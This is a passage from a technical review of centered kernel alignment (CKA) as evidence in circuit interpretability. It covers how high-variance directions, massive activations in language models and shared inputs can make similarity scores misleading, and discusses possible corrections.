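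Ding and colleagues then turned the test into a benchmark. They took ten BERT models with different random starting weights and made 14 versions of each model's representation by deleting between 0 and 767 components. They chose the representation with the highest probe accuracy among the resulting 140 as a reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and the gap in probe accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the index ranked the representations exactly by their accuracy gaps.

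| Layer | CKA | Procrustes distance | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.668 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| 9 | 0.706 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| 11 | 0.797 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

CKA has the lowest correlation at every layer, and the gap is largest at the last. A correlation of 0.75 is still substantial, but rank correlation is easier to score well on because it ignores the size of differences. Within a single network, CKA with the intact representation falls a little at every deletion, so it would order the versions correctly even if most of the differences were in the fifth decimal place. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons between networks, where an intact representation from another network can score lower than a badly damaged copy of the reference.

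When Ding and colleagues varied the layer instead of deleting components, CKA had the highest correlation with accuracy on the same sentiment task, at 0.905, compared with 0.890 for Procrustes distance and 0.829 for PWCCA. This agrees with the layer-matching experiments by Kornblith and colleagues. Moving to another layer changes the large components of a representation, which CKA measures well. Success at matching layers is therefore weak evidence about whether CKA would fall when a subnetwork loses a small component.

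A third benchmark used the networks' own outputs instead of a probe. It covered 100 copies of BERT that had the same pretraining but different random seeds in their final training, which taught them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity scores computed on ordinary sentences tracked these differences. In layer 7, PWCCA, Procrustes distance and CKA all had correlations near 0.65. In the last layer, PWCCA reached 0.574 and Procrustes distance 0.465, but CKA reached only 0.192, which made it a poor guide to which networks behaved differently. On two further tests, involving antonyms and numbers, the average correlations for all three indices were below 0.25.

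### Variance and prediction in language models

A probe can show that information is available without showing that the network uses it. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured the output of GPT-2 small directly. After an early block, two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions held 90% of its variance. Salfati projected the stream onto its leading principal directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

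| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Losing even a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati doesn't report CKA, but the deletion formula gives an estimate. If two directions hold 90% of the variance, CKA at the point of projection would be about 0.997 even in the worst case, where the missing 5% lies all along one direction. The residual stream of the model with eight directions would therefore look almost intact by CKA, although the model has lost most of its ability to predict text.

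This estimate assumes a similar spectrum in all the affected blocks, and it applies only where the projection takes place. The damage may lower CKA more in later layers, because they process input unlike any they received in training. Projection also differs from ablating components, which would not remove exactly the 760 smallest directions. The experiment still shows that directions with almost no weight in CKA can together be essential to a model's output.

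Salfati also added noise of equal size along each principal direction and found that it changed the model's predictions about as much along low-variance directions as along high-variance ones. Salfati multiplies this sensitivity by variance to measure importance and concludes that importance is spread broadly. That doesn't follow, since with uniform sensitivity the product would be as concentrated as the variance. The perplexity figures are better evidence because they come from removing the low-variance directions.

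Variance is concentrated in Pythia-160M as well as in GPT-2. Pythia-160M is one of the models in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of its variance along the largest direction at each layer, measured on 88 articles. The share rises from 5% at the token embeddings to 93% after layer 3 and stays above 90% through layer 7. In untrained copies of the model it never exceeds about 5%, so training produces the concentration. Extreme activations on a few tokens are one likely source.

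Because one direction has 93% of the variance and the next has less than 1%, a subnetwork could keep only the first direction after layer 3 and still have a CKA above 0.999. The copying circuits in Pythia-160M had a median CKA of at least 0.98. If the copying prompts produce a similar spectrum, a circuit could score that high in the middle layers with only one direction intact. In that case, the CKA would add very little to the other evidence for those circuits.

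What CKA can detect depends on the site where it is measured. After the final normalization, the last step before the readout, the largest direction in Pythia-160M holds only 6% of the variance. A subnetwork that preserved only this direction could score at most about 0.83. CKA at this site can therefore detect a general collapse of the representation, but a narrow loss is still hard to find, because deleting a direction with 0.5% of the variance would leave the score above 0.996.

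### Easy and hard features

The example with Mary and John assumed that an irrelevant property of the prompts had far more variance than the answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studies how such differences arise in networks that compute several properties of an input. In the simplest experiment, a small network received a list of binary digits and produced two outputs. One had to copy a single digit (the easy feature), and the other had to report whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even (the hard feature).

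The network learned both features perfectly, and the two were equally important to its task, but the easy feature explained much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters that corresponded to the value of the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

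This is close to the failure in the constructed example, except that training produced the variances in this network. Lampinen and colleagues also confirmed that the network used these representations. Shifting the activations along the direction for one feature reversed the network's output for that feature and left the other output unchanged. Reversing the output for the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if that feature's two values lie closer together.

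Part of the difference in variance arose because the network learned the easy feature long before the hard one. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Rare features also had less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, and adding more easy features pushed the hard feature into components with even less variance. Language models learn many features of varying difficulty and frequency, so a circuit for a rare or complicated behavior may well depend on directions with little variance.

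The bias also affected comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them using RSA, which also gives more weight to high-variance directions when it uses Euclidean distances. Two networks that both computed hard features were rated less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. These were separately trained networks, not subnetworks of one model, but the result shows that variance can make an index rank a candidate that lacks a computation above one that has it.

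*Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) found the same insensitivity on a larger scale, in brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans covered 12,000 to 18,000 small volumes of visual cortex per person. The researchers compared pairs of people using RSA, then reduced one person's data to its first ten principal components and repeated the comparison. The score was nearly identical. But when they examined the dimensions separately and tested them on new images, they found structure shared between people across more than a hundred dimensions. The discarded components were therefore not just noise, though the study doesn't show what role they play in behavior.

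### Losing the largest direction

The deletion formula also implies that a subnetwork can score low and still implement the behavior. Suppose the subnetwork in the example keeps the answer direction and loses the template direction. The later layers never use the template direction, so the subnetwork still outputs the right name on every prompt. But its CKA is √(1 − 10,000/10,001), or about 0.01, compared with 0.99995 when it loses only the answer direction, which removes the behavior.

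In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) ran this kind of deletion on synthetic data. The kth singular value of the data was 100/k, so the largest component held about 61% of the variance. Deleting that component alone reduced CKA from 1 to 0.273.

| Largest components deleted | CKA measured by Raju | CKA from the deletion formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

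The close agreement is a useful check on the formula, but the synthetic data had no task, so the experiment doesn't show a behavior preserved despite a low score. Lampinen and colleagues came closer to showing this. When they deleted the largest components from their trained network instead of the smallest, the hard feature survived better than the easy one.

In circuit research, a subnetwork can score low and still produce the same behavior, because ablation often removes large components unrelated to that behavior. A subnetwork that identifies the right name doesn't need to preserve everything the full model computes about the sentence, so a researcher who required a high CKA might reject it.

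### When the behavior has high variance

A defender of CKA could object that these examples are contrived, because a network's highest-variance directions usually serve the task it was trained on. The layer-matching experiments support this for image classifiers. The deletion formula can show when the objection holds.

If a subnetwork's activations are uncorrelated with the full model's pattern along direction k, its CKA cannot exceed √(1 − λₖ²/S), whatever the subnetwork does in other directions. This is because the k-th term of K adds nothing to the overlap with L but still adds to the size of K. A score above this limit therefore proves that the subnetwork retains some of the pattern.

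The ceiling depends on the prompts as well as the model. In the two-template example, the answer direction always has variance 1, but a researcher can reduce the variance of the other direction by choosing more uniform sentences.

| Variance of the template direction | Highest CKA possible without the answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99995 |
| 4 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.243 |

With the same model, subnetwork and readout, a CKA of 0.98 gives no information about the answer on the varied prompts in the first row, but rules out its complete loss on the uniform prompts in the last row. A circuit study that reports CKA could therefore make the score much more informative by also reporting how much of the variance on its prompts is associated with the correct answer.

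The reply is most plausible close to the output, for behaviors with many possible answers. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences. Just before the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. They suggest this is because noun identity has more possible answers, each with its own output. A circuit that has to produce one of many names may benefit from this, while a circuit that makes a verb agree with a singular or plural noun may not.

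The bias toward easy features had other exceptions. In image classifiers with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as transformers do, shape explained more variance than color even though the networks learned shape more slowly. The pattern reversed when the images contained several objects and the networks had to report relations between them. Some common training methods also gave the hard feature slightly more variance in small networks. Researchers can't predict from a feature's difficulty how much variance its direction will explain, so they have to measure it.

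Principal components have had mixed results in other uses too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that they did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts in language models and at steering the models' output. They did better in some tests of locating a variable inside a model, but generally did worse than simple methods that use labeled examples. In two of the monkey experiments, where the animals judged the color or movement of dots, Cloos and colleagues needed at least several principal components to recover all the information about the task.

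Even when the relevant direction has high variance, scoring above the ceiling shows only that the subnetwork preserves some of the pattern. It may preserve too little for later layers to use, or reverse the pattern's sign, which does not change the CKA score.

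## Outlying examples and extreme activations

A direction can have high variance because all the prompts differ along it, as they did with the two sentence templates, or because one prompt is extreme and the rest hardly differ. Variance is an average of squared deviations, so a prompt 30 times as far from the average as the others adds as much to the variance as 900 of them. CKA then squares the variance, so a few inputs can determine the score. An outlier in both representations raises CKA, while an outlier in only one lowers it.

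### An outlier in both representations

Suppose that one prompt produces the same extreme activation in the full model and in the subnetwork. Each Gram matrix is then the sum of a part that comes from the outlier, A, which is the same in both, and a remainder that comes from the ordinary prompts:

K = A + R and L = A + R′

Three assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The ordinary prompts don't vary along the outlier's direction, so A has no overlap with either remainder. The remainders have equal norms. They are also unrelated, so ⟨R, R′⟩ = 0. If A has three times the norm of R, then

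CKA = ‖A‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖R‖²) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

The similarity score is still 0.9 even though the two runs represent all but one of the prompts in unrelated ways. A reader can check this kind of result by hand with five prompts and two neurons.

| Prompt | Neuron 1, both runs | Neuron 2, full model | Neuron 2, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Template 1, "Mary" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
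| Template 2, "Mary" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Template 1, "John" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Template 2, "John" | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neuron 2 separates the answers in the full model but the templates in the subnetwork, so no readout of the subnetwork could recover the answer for the four ordinary prompts. After centering, neuron 1 is 4 for the outlier and −1 for each of the others, which gives A a norm of 20. The remainders each have a norm of 4, so CKA is 400 / (400 + 16), or about 0.96.

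If the remainders are partly related, with a CKA of c between them, and A is r times as large as each, the score becomes (r² + c) / (r² + 1). With r = 3, the score is between 0.9 and 1 however little the activations on the ordinary prompts agree, so a subnetwork that reproduces the outlier cannot fall below Mechanistic Validity's cutoff of 0.9. Even a subnetwork that gave all the ordinary prompts the same activations would score √0.9, or about 0.95, by the deletion formula.

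The outlier has to be very extreme. If the other 999 of 1,000 prompts vary equally along ten directions, then to reach r = 3 the outlier would have to lie about 31 times as far from the average as a typical prompt. A researcher who picks prompts from a few templates and records one token from each may never encounter an outlier that extreme.

### An outlier in only one representation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some inputs move in one representation and not in the other. They take a centered representation X and a subset S that contains a fraction ρ of the inputs. They then copy X and shift every input outside S by a distance c in a single direction. As c grows without limit, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

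Γ(ρ) × (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D, where Γ(ρ) = ρ / (1 − ρ)

Γ depends only on how many inputs stayed in place. It is 1 when half of them did and close to 0 when few did. The middle fraction compares the squared distances of the average of S and of a typical input from the overall average. It is small when the members of S are scattered around the center. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly.

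Together, the three factors measure how strongly X already separated S from the other inputs. As c grows, the gap between these two groups becomes much larger than any other difference between inputs in the copy, until the copy's Gram matrix shows only which group each input belongs to. CKA stays high only if that division was also the main pattern in X.

A corollary covers the case in which S is a single point, where Γ is 1/(n − 1). Because CKA centers the data, shifting all the other inputs one way is the same as shifting this one the opposite way. For an input at a typical distance from the center, among 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 100, CKA approaches 10 / 9,999, or about 0.001, as the shift grows, even though the two representations agree exactly on the other 9,999 inputs.

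In another corollary, a flat boundary separates S from the remaining inputs, and the shift runs parallel to that boundary. The limit still applies, even though a linear classifier with that boundary gives the same answers with the same margins before and after the shift.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 points from each of two neighboring 1,000-dimensional cubes. When they moved one cube away from the other, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, consistent with the formula's limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. They then took a convolutional network trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer on 10,000 training images. They moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the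 original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the distance was in the thousands.

The theorem and these tests show that CKA can drop while the behavior stays the same. They don't show that CKA can be high when the behavior is missing, though people sometimes cite them for that. Davari and colleagues' evidence for misleadingly high scores comes from separate experiments on untrained networks and on networks optimized to reach a chosen score. In the shared-outlier calculation, a very large r corresponds to moving the same inputs by the same large distance in both representations, which would push CKA toward 1 because both Gram matrices approach the same matrix.

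### Blocks of similar layers

Shared outliers explain why long runs of consecutive layers in very deep or very wide image classifiers had CKA scores close to 1 with one another. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found these blocks of similar layers only where one principal direction held most of the variance, and deleting that direction nearly eliminated them. The layers in a block had high CKA scores even though each one applied a nonlinear transformation to its input.

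*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the dominant direction to a small number of images. Most images had small projections onto this direction, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another with different starting weights. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs had, but plain white images did not.

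When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest positions, the blocks of near-perfect similarity between layers disappeared in all three training runs of the 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The weights were the same before and after, so the similarity had depended on as few as 1% of the images.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained their networks with a penalty that applied whenever one direction held more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, from 94.3% to 94.4% in one CIFAR-10 network and from 74.1% to 75.1% in a network with 100 classes. They caution that such a penalty may have other effects on training, but networks can evidently do the task without the structure that had produced the high scores.

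This comparison shows the shared-outlier effect in trained networks, and the effect is large enough to change a researcher's conclusions. The layers compared came from working networks, so this isn't an example of a failing subnetwork with a high score.

### Massive activations in language models

Language models produce much more extreme outliers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found activations of about 2,600 in the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions out of 4,096, and only on the first token of the text and on the first period or line break. They appear abruptly after the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token. Other models also have them on commas or on words such as "and" and "of".

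Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) had already shown, in *All Bark and No Bite*, that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between words in language models. A rogue dimension has unusual values across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value on a particular token. Sun and colleagues found ten dimensions in LLaMA2-7B with large values on many tokens, and neither of the two dimensions with massive activations was among them. For CKA, massive activations are the clearer case of outlying rows because they make only a few tokens extreme.

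The model needs its massive activations, but it uses them as constants that contain almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues found that setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on one set of articles from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. A subnetwork therefore has to reproduce them to work at all, but reproducing them is not evidence that it performs any particular task.

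They can also account for nearly all the variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the residual stream at about 55,000 words in English sentences and counted the principal directions needed to explain 90% of the variance.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 835 | 1 | 452 |
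| OLMo-2-7B | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

The collapse to one direction coincided with very large activations, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Llama models may still have massive activations. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found unusually long vectors in every Llama model it examined, including version 3.1, especially on the initial token. Llama's tokenizer normally places a special start token before the text. If the massive activations were on that token, recording only words would have missed them. In GPT-2, the first word of a sentence is usually the first token, so some of the recorded words would have been outliers. The difference in the table may therefore come partly from which tokens the researchers recorded.

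### Which rows enter the comparison

The same question arises for any circuit study that reports CKA. In the running example, the representation has one row per prompt, recorded at the last token. GPT-2's massive activations are on the first token, so the comparison doesn't include them. The variance may therefore be much less concentrated in one direction than figures computed over all tokens suggest.

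An extreme value that is identical in every row also has no effect, because centering subtracts it. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) compared the input and output of a model's first layer at a special token that starts every text. The entire input vector there was the same for every text, so centering turned it into zeros and CKA came out near zero.

Centering removes the average of a nearly constant activation but leaves its deviations, which can still make up most of the variance. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across texts with a standard deviation of 141, and the next averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. The ordinary activations that Sun and colleagues sampled had standard deviations of 0.6 or less. Even if every other dimension had a standard deviation of 0.6, the two massive ones would account for about 95% of the variance among first tokens.

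Outliers affect the score most directly when every token position is a separate row, because the first tokens then lie far from all the others. They can also affect it when activations are averaged over the tokens of each text. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) used such averages to compare GPT-2 with a smaller model that imitates it, on texts of 64 to 256 tokens. An activation of 2,560 on the first token adds 40 to the average of a 64-token text and 10 to the average of a 256-token text. If both models have massive activations, the similarity the paper measured may partly reflect text length.

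### What a subnetwork needs to reproduce the outliers

A very small part of a network can produce massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that these activations depend on one number in the input to a particular feed-forward layer. When that number is extreme enough, the layer's output has massive activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 99.65% of the tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary trigger massive activations when they come first in a prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same linear map to it in every prompt.

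A subnetwork that keeps this feed-forward layer and its triggering input should therefore reproduce the massive activations, whatever else it lacks. Treating each token position as a row gives a rough estimate of how high its score could be. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in standard GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the others. Suppose that it also lies ten times as far from the average of the other tokens as they typically do. The prompt about Mary and John has 13 tokens, so one row in 13 is an outlier. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, r is at least 100/13, or 7.7, and CKA is at least 0.98, even if the two runs represent the other 12 tokens in unrelated ways.

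The usual ways of running a subnetwork make it more likely to score high without implementing the behavior. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, so any set of heads they tested would have kept the layer that produces the outliers. If a circuit excludes that layer, mean ablation at each position would restore the massive activations, which are nearly equal to their averages. Resample ablation would do much the same. Only zero ablation would remove them, and it would probably break the model as well as lower the score.

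This is an inference from how massive activations arise, not a measured result for circuits. One could test it by computing CKA for random subnetworks of the same size, with and without the first token.

The closest direct evidence compares whole models. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the larger Qwen3-4B. The two scored 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99. Across the middle layers it averaged 0.98 for nearly every pairing, so it couldn't identify which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues found that a few dimensions with massive activations dominated the score. Removing those dimensions lowered a different index, the cosine similarity after mapping one model's activations into the other's space, from 0.88 to 0.29.

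The two models had an almost perfect similarity score despite a large gap in mathematical ability. But both can write fluent text and probably share many computations, so some of the similarity could be real.

*Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) found a similar band of saturated scores in the middle layers when comparing Pythia-1.4B with Pythia-410M at all token positions. Yenugula relied instead on how well a linear map could predict one model's activations from the other's on new texts. The cause of the saturation is unknown, but both models were also in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. If two separately trained models can score close to 1 in these layers, a circuit that uses one model's own weights can do so even more easily.

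### Dropping, clipping and rescaling

The simplest remedy is to exclude the outlying tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. One early token caused this, so the study excluded the first position before computing CKA. CKA would have been less affected because, unlike cosine similarity, it centers the activations. Still, excluding the first token does little harm when that token is irrelevant.

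The first token is sometimes relevant. In the running example, it is "Mary", one of the two names the circuit has to handle, so a researcher would do better to add a neutral start token to every prompt and exclude that instead. Massive activations on "and" or on punctuation are harder to correct for, because excluding all such tokens could remove positions that the circuit uses.

Clipping keeps every token but limits its largest values. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values and scales each vector to length 1 before computing CKA. In a model with 768 dimensions, that threshold changes about 38 numbers per vector on average, though only a few of them may be massive. Later layers receive the unclipped vectors, so a high score after clipping is weaker evidence of what those layers could do with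 their input.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This affects some results more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared rankings of LLaMA2 similarities before and after standardizing and found a correlation of 0.96 for natural English sentences, but only 0.65 for neutral ones.

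Standardizing causes several problems for CKA. The score depends on the choice of axes, so rotating a representation can change it. Dimensions with almost no variance get as much weight as the rest, even if they contain mostly noise. Some unusual dimensions are also useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that they help models favor frequent words. If a researcher standardizes the full and ablated runs separately, a dimension that ablation has shrunk to 1% of its normal range returns to full size, which hides the damage. Using the full model's standard deviations for both runs avoids this last problem.

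Timkey and van Schijndel also consider deleting the largest principal directions. This removes the outliers' influence, but also the behavior if the answer has high variance. Changing the kernel is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tried kernels based on cosines and on distances. The blocks were weaker than with linear CKA, but both kernels were still sensitive to the dominant images. Leaving those images out removed the blocks with every kernel.

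Correcting for outliers doesn't ensure that similarity tracks behavior. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model to match the larger one's activations, and its score on MATH-500 dropped sharply to 11.3%. When they excluded the massive dimensions from the training objective, the score was even lower, at 5.6%.

Narrow losses are a separate problem from outliers. In the two-template example, no prompt is an outlier, and neither dropping tokens nor clipping at the 95th percentile would change the subnetwork's score of 0.99995. Standardizing would lower it to 0.71 if the template and the answer each had its own neuron. If both were spread over many neurons, the template would still account for most of the variance in each neuron, and the score would stay close to 1.

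## Similarity inherited from shared inputs and shared components

High-variance directions and outliers raise CKA only if both runs reproduce them. They often do, partly because both runs process the same prompts. Large differences between inputs survive in the activations of almost any network, so two networks can arrange the prompts similarly without sharing any learned computation. A subnetwork and its full model also share the embedding and every component the subnetwork retains, which puts identical terms into both residual streams.

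### Randomized networks with a score of 0.99

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared two pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. They made the first pair from two copies of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by separately adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight in each copy. The second pair was the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. The table shows the similarity scores for the first layer, before and after a correction for the inputs.

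| Pair | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two randomized networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned networks | 0.95 | 0.72 |

By ordinary CKA, the two randomized networks were more alike than the two trained ones. Small samples bias CKA upward, and 20 images is a very small sample, but a wide random layer can be expected to score high on any number of images. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², and that it has p neurons. Averaged over the possible weights, the inner product of the layer's outputs for two inputs x and x′ is

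pσ² (x · x′)

The layer therefore multiplies every entry of the inputs' Gram matrix by roughly the same constant, which does not change CKA. For two layers with independent random weights, CKA is about 1/(1 + D/p), where D is the participation ratio of the inputs, a measure of their effective dimensions, and p is the number of neurons in each layer. With ten effective dimensions and 512 neurons, CKA is about 0.98. A nonlinearity after the layer makes this formula less exact but usually preserves the main pattern of similarities between inputs.

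Davari and colleagues found the same problem when they compared networks that behaved differently. They trained one nine-layer network to classify CIFAR-10 images and another to memorize random labels for the same images, and left a third untrained. Only the first could classify new images. The early layers of all three still had high CKA scores with one another, even when the networks started from different random weights. But the filters in these layers looked very different, and linear probes on the first two layers differed in how well they recovered the correct classes.

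These scores are high even though the behavior is absent, but they come from layers close to the pixels, where even the working network has done little of the computation its task requires. This is a reason to disregard high CKA in early layers when evaluating a circuit claim, or at least to avoid averaging it with the scores of later layers.

### Regressing out the inputs

The correction by Cui and colleagues treats the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. They fit K₀ to each network's Gram matrix by least squares and subtract the fitted part:

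K′ = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ‖K₀‖²

They do the same for L. The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so they set these to zero, rescale the result and compute CKA on it.

If we leave out the eigenvalue step, the corrected score depends on just three ordinary CKA scores. Let c be the CKA between the two networks, and let c₁ and c₂ be each network's CKA with the inputs. Then

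corrected CKA = (c − c₁c₂) / (√(1 − c₁²) √(1 − c₂²))

This is the formula for a partial correlation. If two networks have a CKA of 0.95 with each other and 0.97 with the inputs, the corrected score is only 0.15. If their CKA with the inputs is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.86. The same raw score can therefore be almost entirely inherited from the inputs or mostly independent of them. Solving the formula for the ResNet scores in the table gives a CKA with the pixels of about 0.99 for the randomized networks, compared with about 0.91 for the trained pair.

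Cui and colleagues then tested whether the correction helps tell trained networks from random ones. They made 50 random networks, either by adding large noise to the pretrained network's weights or by permuting them, and compared every pair to get a null baseline. They also trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each with the ImageNet network. They counted a trained pair as detected if its score was above the upper end of the baseline's 95% interval. Each cell below gives the percentage for the noise baseline first, then the permutation baseline. For the last column, they regressed out the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs'.

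| Block | CKA | Corrected for inputs | Corrected for previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 42%, 100% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 78% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 4% |
| 7 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 12% |

The correction clearly helps in blocks 3 and 4, but from block 5 on it detects almost nothing. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones, with or without the correction for inputs. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes, so the networks learn different high-level features. If so, the low scores for trained pairs don't indicate a flaw in the index. The high scores for random pairs are still a problem, because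 they show that a deep layer can score high without training.

The researchers also tested whether similarity follows behavior. They trained 50 copies of one architecture from different starting weights and chose the copy with the best accuracy on corrupted images as a reference. They then correlated each copy's distance from the reference with its gap in accuracy. For accuracy on corrupted images, the average rank correlation was 0.139 with CKA and 0.145 after correcting for inputs. For accuracy on ordinary images, it rose from 0.163 to 0.167. All 50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, which left little variation to predict. Still, the results give no reason to think that correcting for inputs turns CKA into a measure of behavior.

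The correction helped much more when the inputs differed in kind. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the model's similarity to its original version was −0.358 with ordinary CKA and 0.924 with the corrected index. Most circuit studies use prompts of one kind, so they have less to gain from the correction.

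### Features that vary together

Two networks can also arrange inputs similarly while responding to different properties of those inputs, if the properties vary together. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this using RSA and calls it the mimic effect.

One network learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Others learned from copies of the images in which the position of a single added pixel gave away the class. For one of these, the distances between the ten pixel positions were set to match the distances between classes in the ordinary network's representation. All the networks trained with the added pixel classified the modified images perfectly but were near chance on images without it.

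On the modified images, the RSA score between the pixel network with matched positions and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Pixel networks with unmatched positions scored much lower. On the original images, all the pixel networks scored low. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test images the modulation effect.

In a further experiment, the researchers placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories instead of tuning their positions. Pixels for animate things went in one part of the image and pixels for inanimate things in another, with the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained to rely on these pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Any property of the images that follows the same hierarchy, such as color or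 texture, could have this effect.

In these experiments, the pixel network gave the right answers on the modified images, where RSA was high, and failed on the original images, where RSA was low. Neither set of images therefore shows a high score accompanying a failure. The experiments do show that a high score doesn't establish a shared mechanism, and that it may not carry over to inputs where the properties are no longer correlated.

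With CKA, the same effect can also give a high score to a subnetwork that doesn't perform the behavior on the tested prompts. Suppose the answer is always "Mary" in one prompt template and always "John" in the other. At the chosen site, the full model's activations vary only along the answer direction. The subnetwork's activations no longer vary along that direction, but they still separate the templates along another, which the readout ignores. Both representations split the prompts into the same two groups, so CKA is exactly 1, even though the subnetwork's logit difference is the same for every prompt.

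In this example, CKA is the square of the correlation between template and answer. If half the prompts use each template and the template predicts the answer 95% of the time, the correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81. If each template occurs equally often with each answer, CKA is 0.

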